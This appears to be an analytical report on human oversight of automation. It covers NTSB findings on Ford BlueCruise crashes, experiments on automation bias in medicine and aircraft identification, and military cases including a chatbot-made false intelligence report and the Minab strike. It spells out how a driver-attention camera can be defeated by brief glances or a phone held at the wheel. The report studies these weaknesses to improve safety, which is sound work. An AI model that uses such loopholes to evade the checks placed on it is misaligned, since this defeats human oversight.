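The third system, forward collision warning, needs less certainty to activate. In Philadelphia, it requested an alert within the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for anyone to react. The San Antonio car did not request emergency braking. The module that should have stored its other sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, so there is no way to know whether the car's radar or camera detected the Honda.

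Ford representatives told the NTSB that these failures reflect the limits of sensors across the industry. They did not expect any current camera and radar system to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed at night. The NTSB agreed that the cars' systems likely could not have prevented the crashes.

This explanation means that at 72 mph the driver was effectively the only protection against hitting a stopped car. Ford's manual told owners to keep their eyes on the road, but not that cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph, and it gave the car's maximum speed as the upper limit for emergency braking. The manual did warn that the system might perform worse at night. An owner who had read all of it could still reasonably have expected the car to brake for the Honda.

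A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph, and to activate at up to about 90 mph, including at night. In an NTSB example of the possible benefit, a car travelling at 74 mph starts braking at the distance a car at 62 mph needs to stop in time, and hits the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph. One study estimates that the risk of serious or fatal injury is less than 1% in such a collision, compared with 76% at 74 mph. But the standard does not specify how early braking must start above 62 mph, so a car could meet it and still hit a stopped vehicle very hard.

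### How a camera judges attention

A driver monitoring system estimates whether the driver is paying attention to the road. Most use a small camera with infrared lighting so they also work at night. Software finds the face, locates features such as the corners of the eyes, and estimates which way the head and eyes are pointing. It then extends a line from the eyes in that direction to find which zone of the car it passes through. Ford's zones include the windscreen, instruments, central screen, side windows and footwells, and only gaze through the windscreen counts as attentive.

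In the 2022 Mach-E, a timer starts when the driver looks away from the windscreen and triggers an alert after five seconds. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts become more insistent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops. A single 0.2-second glance at the windscreen normally resets the timer. A driver could therefore look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking away without receiving an alert.

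The San Antonio driver's longest look away in the last five seconds lasted 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to its limit, and the car classed him as attentive throughout. The NTSB compares Ford's rules with the criteria of Euro NCAP, a European car-safety rating programme:

| Behaviour | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP (October 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
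| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Detected at 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Counts as looking at the road | System must detect it |

The stricter rules might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but most of the look that triggered the first alert came before that period. Without that part, the records document only 10 to 13 seconds of looking away. Adding up short looks away might have triggered another alert, unless he had reset the count by looking at the road for two seconds. The three-second limit would have triggered the second alert at least two seconds earlier, when the car was 67 m further back. The two-second reset might have helped most, because a driver who has to look at the road for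 that long has a better chance of recognising that a vehicle is not moving.

Investigators found a different weakness when they tested the monitor with a phone in November 2024. They put a man in the driving seat of a stationary Mach-E, matched his position to that of the Philadelphia driver, and had him hold a phone at the top of the wheel, first sideways and then upright. Whenever he looked at the phone, the monitor recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel without the phone, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments.

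The difference arises because a phone sticks up above the wheel, so the line from the driver's eyes to the phone continues through the windscreen to the road. The software uses the direction of that line, but not how far away the driver is looking. Ford's camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so a phone between the wheel and the windscreen is mostly outside its view. A more precise eye tracker would not solve this, because the direction is the same. The system would need to detect the phone itself, perhaps with a second camera, or detect that the driver's eyes stay still when a driver watching traffic would look around.

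A monitor that passed every test in the table would still have classed the Volvo drivers who crashed as attentive, because they were looking straight at the object. A camera can measure where drivers look, and perhaps for how long, but not whether they understand that they need to brake.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitor in its new vehicles to add up short distractions, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it, and time its alerts to keep glances away from the road short. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to reduce how far above the posted limit drivers can set the speed-limiting system. These cars allowed up to 20 mph above the limit.

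Requiring emergency braking to stay on would have made no difference in either crash, because neither driver had switched it off. Limiting the speed could have helped a great deal in Philadelphia, but only if BlueCruise could not run without the limiter. The NTSB infers that the limiter was off, because even its most permissive setting would have held the car to 65 mph. A limiter would probably have helped less in San Antonio, where the driver was less than 5 mph over the limit. The Philadelphia crash also strongly supports the NTSB's older recommendation that all new cars detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit impaired driving. Congress had required a rule on such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline.

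The NTSB wants NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines on how manufacturers should combine the systems. The case for common rules holds even if BlueCruise is no worse than other systems. The NTSB praised Ford for restricting hands-free driving to mapped motorways and monitoring drivers' eyes, and both the IIHS and *Consumer Reports* had rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors.

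### Blame without data

The remaining recommendations concern crash records. US manufacturers must report serious crashes to NHTSA if partial automation was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash, but they can report only the crashes they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

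Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 such crashes and Ford reported 35. These totals are not a fair comparison of safety, because Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes from data that the cars transmit, while Ford's transmitted data did not include whether the airbags had deployed. They also don't account for how many cars each company has on the road or how far people drive with the systems on. The NTSB therefore recommended that new cars with partial automation notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and record what the system was doing.

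Without such records, a driver's account can be misleading, as it was after a crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street at more than 70 mph, crossed a lawn and broke through the brick wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. According to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), the NTSB reported in July that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

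These early findings explain the car's speed but not why he pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake or misunderstood what the car was about to do. NHTSA is conducting its own investigation of the crash, separate from its inquiry into how Tesla's software handles poor visibility. If the software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, the crash belongs in NHTSA's database, alongside crashes in which the software itself drove a car into something.

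## When operators accept wrong advice

A driver supervising partial automation has to notice when the car is about to make a mistake. Many other aids instead give the operator an answer to accept or reject, such as "buoy" or "probably cancer". Researchers can study this kind of reliance quite directly by planting wrong answers and counting how many people accept them.

### Trust that fits the case

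People rely on an aid not only because they trust it but also to save time or reduce their workload (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). Many experiments therefore measure reliance directly, by recording a person's answer before and after they see the aid's.

For trust to be well calibrated, it must match the aid's reliability in the current conditions as well as on average. Suppose the camera system's labels are right 95% of the time on clear nights and 60% of the time in rain. If it rains one night in seven, they are right 90% of the time overall. An officer who always gives them 90% trust is slightly too sceptical on clear nights and far too trusting in rain. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes such differences in capability. They also wanted trust to be specific, changing with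 the component in use and the current conditions.

### What the operator adds

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the aid is right, and $h$ the share in which the operator would be right alone. The operator accepts a share $a$ of the right advice and a share $b$ of the wrong advice, and otherwise decides alone. Their joint accuracy is:

$$A=p\,[a+(1-a)h]+(1-p)(1-b)h$$

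Suppose the camera system labels 90% of objects correctly, and the officer would label 80% correctly without it. If the officer accepts 95% of the system's correct labels and 80% of its wrong ones, their joint accuracy is 90.7%, barely better than the system alone. If the officer accepts only 30% of the wrong labels, joint accuracy rises to 94.7%, or 40 fewer mistakes per 1,000 objects.

An officer who cannot tell right labels from wrong ones accepts both equally often, so $a=b$. The formula then reduces to $ap+(1-a)h$, a weighted average of the two accuracies, which cannot exceed the better one. To beat both accuracies, the officer has to accept right labels more often than wrong ones.

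Being more suspicious of every label does not achieve this. If the officer who cut acceptance of wrong labels to 30% also accepted fewer correct ones, the gain would shrink, and it would disappear once acceptance of correct labels fell to about 73%.

In the model, $h$ is constant across cases, but people and machines often find the same cases hard. Rain that hides a boat from the camera also hides it from the officer. If the officer is still right 80% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when the system is wrong, cutting acceptance of wrong labels from 80% to 30% raises joint accuracy from 90.1% to 92.1%. This gain is half the previous one because an officer who rejects a wrong label often replaces it with another wrong answer.

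### Wrong advice in cockpits and on medical images

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. During an engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots using it, 75% complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. The difference of 50 percentage points measures the automation's effect better than the 75% does, because some pilots would have shut down the wrong engine anyway.

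Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when an operator never looks at the evidence that contradicts the aid, and strong automation bias when the operator has seen that evidence and still defers to the aid. An officer who accepts the label "buoy" without looking out of the window shows the weak form. One who has watched the "buoy" change course and still accepts the label shows the strong form. Counting wrong answers does not distinguish the two forms, although the first officer might have made the right decision after one glance.

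The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the design and results of the most widely cited medical experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers showed them suggested ratings prepared for the study, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

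*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal: no AI | Brain scans rated normal: false AI finding |
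|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram results show a large difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions, but they don't compare either with unaided reading. Right suggestions should make readers at least as accurate as they would be alone, so their unaided accuracy was probably no higher than about 80% and may have been much lower. If inexperienced readers would have rated half of the images correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points, half the 60-point gap between right and wrong suggestions.

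Even so, the inexperienced readers gained little from using their own judgment. If the figures for right suggestions apply to the other 28 images, they were correct on about 62% of the 40. Copying every suggestion would have given them 70%. The most experienced readers scored about 71%, almost the same as copying.

An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a commercial product, and the ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radiologists can follow bad advice, but not of how often they do so at work.

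### Experience and training

Experience made readers less susceptible to wrong advice in both experiments, but the most experienced readers appeared unaffected only in the aneurysm experiment. Each group in that experiment made only 30 ratings of scans with false findings, so a real loss of several percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that studies conflicted on whether experts showed automation bias, even when the kinds of AI support were similar. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable.

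Part of the disagreement may come from the type of error. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Knowledge of mammograms helps a radiologist recognise a wrong rating on the screen, but it helps less when the aid gives no alert to prompt the radiologist to look.

People's knowledge of AI could affect whether they accept its advice, separately from their knowledge of the task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most.

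In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 702 of the younger, university-educated participants with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft. After most answers, the researchers gave them a recommendation, chosen at random to be right or wrong, and let them change their answer.

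The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%. (The paper also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are lower because they include trials in which the AI was right.)

The gap may reflect skill at the task more than attitudes to AI. In the practice rounds, cadets classified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, so some of the public's switches may have been sensible rather than biased. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge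 that they cannot prove West Point's training caused the gap.

The cadets also responded more than the public did to what they were told about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. For the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's tables give much higher overall switching rates than its text, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages.) The cadets matched their trust to the adviser's stated credentials, which were unrelated to how often its advice was right. Doing so improves trust calibration only when the credentials are accurate.

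### Anchoring and time pressure

When an aid's advice is a number, operators can move their own answer part of the way towards it instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. This effect is called anchoring. The model above leaves out anchoring because it treats rejected advice as if the operator had never seen it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both effects in 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, which matters because one kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. They first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with estimates from real AI software. The software was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

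With AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the software and moved their estimate across the 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The changes therefore made decisions about the genetic test slightly worse overall, even though the estimates became more accurate on average.

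Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other medical fields. The 7% is much lower than the failure rates in the mammogram experiment partly because it is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the software was right or the expert was already wrong. The share of wrong advice that experts accepted, $b$ in the model, must be higher. However, no group repeated the task without AI. Some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and practice might explain some of the improvement in accuracy.

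The anchoring effect was clearer. Each extra percentage point in the software's estimate raised the expert's final estimate by 0.44 points, and each extra point in the expert's own first estimate raised it by 0.55. If the software's estimate were 40% instead of 20%, the expert's final estimate would be about nine points higher.

Giving the software nearly half the weight can be reasonable, because equal weights are best when two estimates are equally accurate and have independent errors, as in the sensor fusion example. But the weight should fall sharply when the software is wrong. The experts did give poor advice less weight, but it still influenced them.

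For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. The number of harmful changes was the same with and without it, at 19 in 280. But the weight the experts gave the software's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown, and a separate measure of reliance also rose. The average error in the harmful cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. That difference could be chance, because each condition had only 19 such cases and they varied widely. Time pressure therefore seems to have moved estimates closer to the software's without making experts change their decisions more often. Earlier experiments on time pressure had mixed results, and some found that people relied on automation less when in a hurry.

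Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the software slightly less, while those who were more confident in their final, AI-assisted estimates had relied on it more. The second result may mean that confidence increases reliance, or that agreeing with a machine makes people more confident.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* offers some support for the second explanation. Trainee radiologists explained why they revised their mammogram assessments after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, so any increase in confidence was not an independent check on the AI.

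### The effort of checking and correcting

People may also accept wrong advice because rejecting it takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) separated the effort of rejecting advice from the difficulty of spotting the error. Their 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to find and enter the correct one.

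Participants with the extra step rejected fewer of the suggested figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. In the model's terms, the extra work raised both $a$ and $b$, and it worked like a higher alert threshold. The step is therefore more dangerous where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as when an officer has to fill in a form to dispute the label "buoy".

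The difficulty of recognising the error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. In one table, a correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular rule, and 21% of participants accepted it. A single value of $h$ can therefore mislead, because an operator who catches most of an aid's obvious errors may catch very few of the subtle ones, and most of a better aid's remaining errors may be subtle.

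When advice is hard to check, operators can show automation bias even if they have no other task. In the complacency experiments, people monitored automation well when it was their only task. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in single tasks such as looking for cancer on scans and interpreting heart recordings. An operator can easily see that a gauge has left its normal range, but a radiologist who doubts an AI's rating has to interpret the whole image again.

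In the annotation experiment, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Participants with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, although over half of the participants had not taken the attitude survey. The sceptics' advantage may depend on the test, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, sceptics would have far fewer errors to catch and more correct suggestions to reject by mistake.

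### Rejecting right advice

Operators can also rely too little on a system. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research from 2015 in which people who had seen an algorithm make errors avoided it afterwards, even though it outperformed human judgement. This is called algorithm aversion. If the officer in the model ignores the camera system after seeing it make one bad mistake, accuracy falls from 90.7% to the officer's own 80%.

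Visible errors do not always have this effect. In the annotation experiment, the first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest, yet both groups treated later suggestions in much the same way. They could check each figure against the table, so they had less need to judge the AI by its record. Operators who cannot check an aid's answers have little besides its record to judge it by.

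Pride or embarrassment may also play a part. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on whether people reject AI advice because of how following it makes them look. Participants knew that the advice was right 85% of the time, while their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. The treatment group followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower, at 78.2%. The drop in accuracy is consistent with the drop in advice followed, since replacing the AI's answer with one's own lowered expected accuracy by 60 points, and 4.5% of 60 is 2.7.

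In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues report a far larger figure, with algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials among both cadets and the public. This is not a safe estimate of how often people reject good advice. The trials are described as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the percentages appear to include rounds in which it agreed. If so, someone who kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed would count as averse to it. Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The percentages are based on nearly the same numbers, 1,592 and 516.

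The pathologists provide better evidence that experts can resist an aid in their own field. They crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the software in only 12% of their assessments. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the software was right. As a result, they avoided some of its errors but also missed some of its corrections.

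### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

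| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did substantially better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss was concentrated in tasks where the AI was better than the person. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so a likely explanation is that people overrode good advice or failed to recognise bad advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

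They illustrate this with two tasks in which the AI was right 73% of the time. In one, people had to identify fake hotel reviews, and they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. The joint-accuracy model gives the same result for people who accept 78% of the advice with no ability to tell right from wrong. In the other task, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. No weighted average of 73% and 81% can reach 90%, so these people must have accepted right advice more often than wrong advice. Accepting 98% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, for example, would produce that score. These figures are rough, since they appear to come from an experiment with only 22 to 25 participants in each condition, reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, 2023).

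Results also varied widely around these averages, and comparing the combination with the better of the person or the software alone does not suit every job. That comparison makes sense when software can read a scan as well as a doctor, because the doctor's involvement may not improve the result. A ship's camera system cannot keep the watch by itself, so the comparison with an unaided officer is more useful, and on that comparison the meta-analysis is encouraging. But the people working alone in these experiments had not spent years using an aid, so the 0.64 does not account for any skill lost through long use.

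Because the analysis ends in mid-2023, it excludes most experiments with today's models. If the pattern holds, better AI would outperform people on more tasks, and giving a person the final say on those tasks would reduce accuracy. That would not follow if people learned which cases the AI gets wrong, or if they stopped deciding every case. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was 0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

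## Machine errors passed along a chain of command

In the experiments on wrong advice, the person making the decision could see the aid's output and often the evidence behind it. A military commander may see neither if an analyst uses the aid and another officer puts the analyst's conclusion into a report or onto a map. The commander may then act on the aid's error without knowing that a machine was involved.

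### How an error gains authority

Suppose a ship's camera software labels a faint light "fishing vessel" with a confidence score of 0.6. The officer radios the coastguard that there is a fishing vessel at that position, and the coastguard adds a symbol to its map. Neither the radio message nor the map includes the score or the fact that nobody on the ship saw more than a light. An hour later, a rescue coordinator sees the same symbol on the map that a confirmed sighting would have produced.

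The error can also appear to gain support. Suppose that reports like this one are right 80% of the time, and that before any report the vessel had an even chance of being a fishing vessel. If two independent reports agree, they are right 94% of the time. But if the second report comes from a patrol boat whose crew read the coastguard's map, there is still only one source. A coordinator who counts two will put the risk of error at 6% when it is 20%.

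Approvals can mislead in a similar way, because a report carries the same three signatures whether or not all three people examined the original evidence. If all three examine it and each independently catches 70% of errors, only 2.7% of errors get past all of them. If the second and third read only the finished report, which looks in order, 30% get through.

For *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) spoke to Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Schneider said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from or to tell colleagues how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while being less able to see where the data came from.

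### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident in September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's account, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

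The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format. When a trained person had to write each one, the format was at least weak evidence that someone had worked through the sources. Software can now put an unchecked answer in the same format in seconds.

Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The boarding did not go ahead.

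It is unclear what prompted this late check, since Keating notes that CNN's account does not explain exactly how the error came to light. A rule may have required officers to trace the report to its sources before a boarding, which would mean a safeguard worked, though very late, or the forces may have been lucky that one official had doubts. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives some reason to suspect luck. It cites intelligence experts who told CNN that parts of the US government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying their output.

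The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the whole account rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or which AI tool the analyst had used. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the chatbot invented a fact, misread the manifest or repeated an error from the intelligence it retrieved. One source's statement that the report "almost started a war" is a judgement about how China would have reacted.

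### The Maven Smart System

The chatbot case involved one analyst and one ship, whereas the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines information for much of the US military. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, describes two parts of the wider programme, Project Maven. One is a set of computer vision models, trained on drone footage and other images, that detect people and vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System itself, which shows the different streams of data in a single display. Google was the military's first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place.

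The system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, lists satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports among the system's sources. Commanders can use the system to choose targets and direct forces.

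Combining such different sources is harder than combining range estimates from a radar and a camera, because a database entry that classifies a building as a barracks has no standard deviation by which to weight it. Software can give an old entry less weight only if someone has recorded when and how it was last checked.

The speed gains are large, if the claims are accurate. Officials told Bloomberg that staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. In Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, makes a stronger claim, that one person can now do in four hours what previously took 50 people two weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, this reduces 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar also argues that AI tools make safety checks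 and target verification more consistent, but the hours saved do not show whether one person with the system catches as many errors as the 50 did.

A correct detection can also contribute to a mistake. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. Detecting the vehicle did not establish whether the people inside were a threat, but during the raid, the detection itself may have made the vehicle seem more suspicious.

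Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven's models reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the US military introduced them in December 2017. According to the headline, harm increased. However, the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so it is difficult to separate the software's effect from other changes in the campaign.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156 dead and Iranian state media's count of at least 182.

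The strongest evidence concerns outdated US targeting records, which still classified the school's site as military. The land had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound in 2013, but a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. This is a far more serious case of the stale data described earlier.

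An analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the note never reached the people drawing up the strike list. The list therefore left out direct evidence that the record was wrong, whereas the map in the coastguard example left out a measure of uncertainty.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the dates above, because an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and playground. The imagery may have been older or less detailed than the finding suggests, or the officials may not have recognised what they saw.

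Unnamed officials have given two main accounts of why nobody corrected the record before the strike. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that old records needed checking. According to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, CNN's sources said commanders set these alerts aside to move quickly. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached many fixed sites.

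In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation who said that some personnel at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

The two accounts describe different faults. Commanders who saw the warnings and overrode them knowingly accepted a risk, and better detection of old records would have changed little. Staff who assumed the record was sound because Maven showed no warning made an omission error. Both could have happened if the alerts appeared only in another system, but the published accounts do not establish whether Maven's users could see them.

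Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Sankar later called Bloomberg's reporting wrong and said human error was the likely cause, though he also said people should wait for the final investigation. Human error does not rule out Bloomberg's account, because over-reliance is a human error too. It is still unclear whether the system's design, or the way the military introduced it, encouraged that error.

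There is no evidence that AI chose to attack the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, who said humans made the final decisions about what to strike and when.

They had little time for those decisions and fewer specialists to help. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, and ten people would have about 14 minutes. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, though such a review was not mandatory and might not have revealed the mistake.

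In September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. This finding concerns the country's duty to check its targets and does not establish how much Maven contributed.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, which relays further Bloomberg coverage, describes dozens of adjustments to Maven, new public data on where civilians are, and AI checks of what a building is used for. Some defence officials and experts still privately see a high chance of a similar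 strike.

The new public data could help because it does not depend on the old military record. A second AI that read only that record would probably repeat the record's mistake. The checks also risk making staff rely too much on Maven, since those who already expected it to catch stale intelligence now have better reason to. Whether that trust is justified depends on how many wrong targets the checks miss, and there are no published figures on this.

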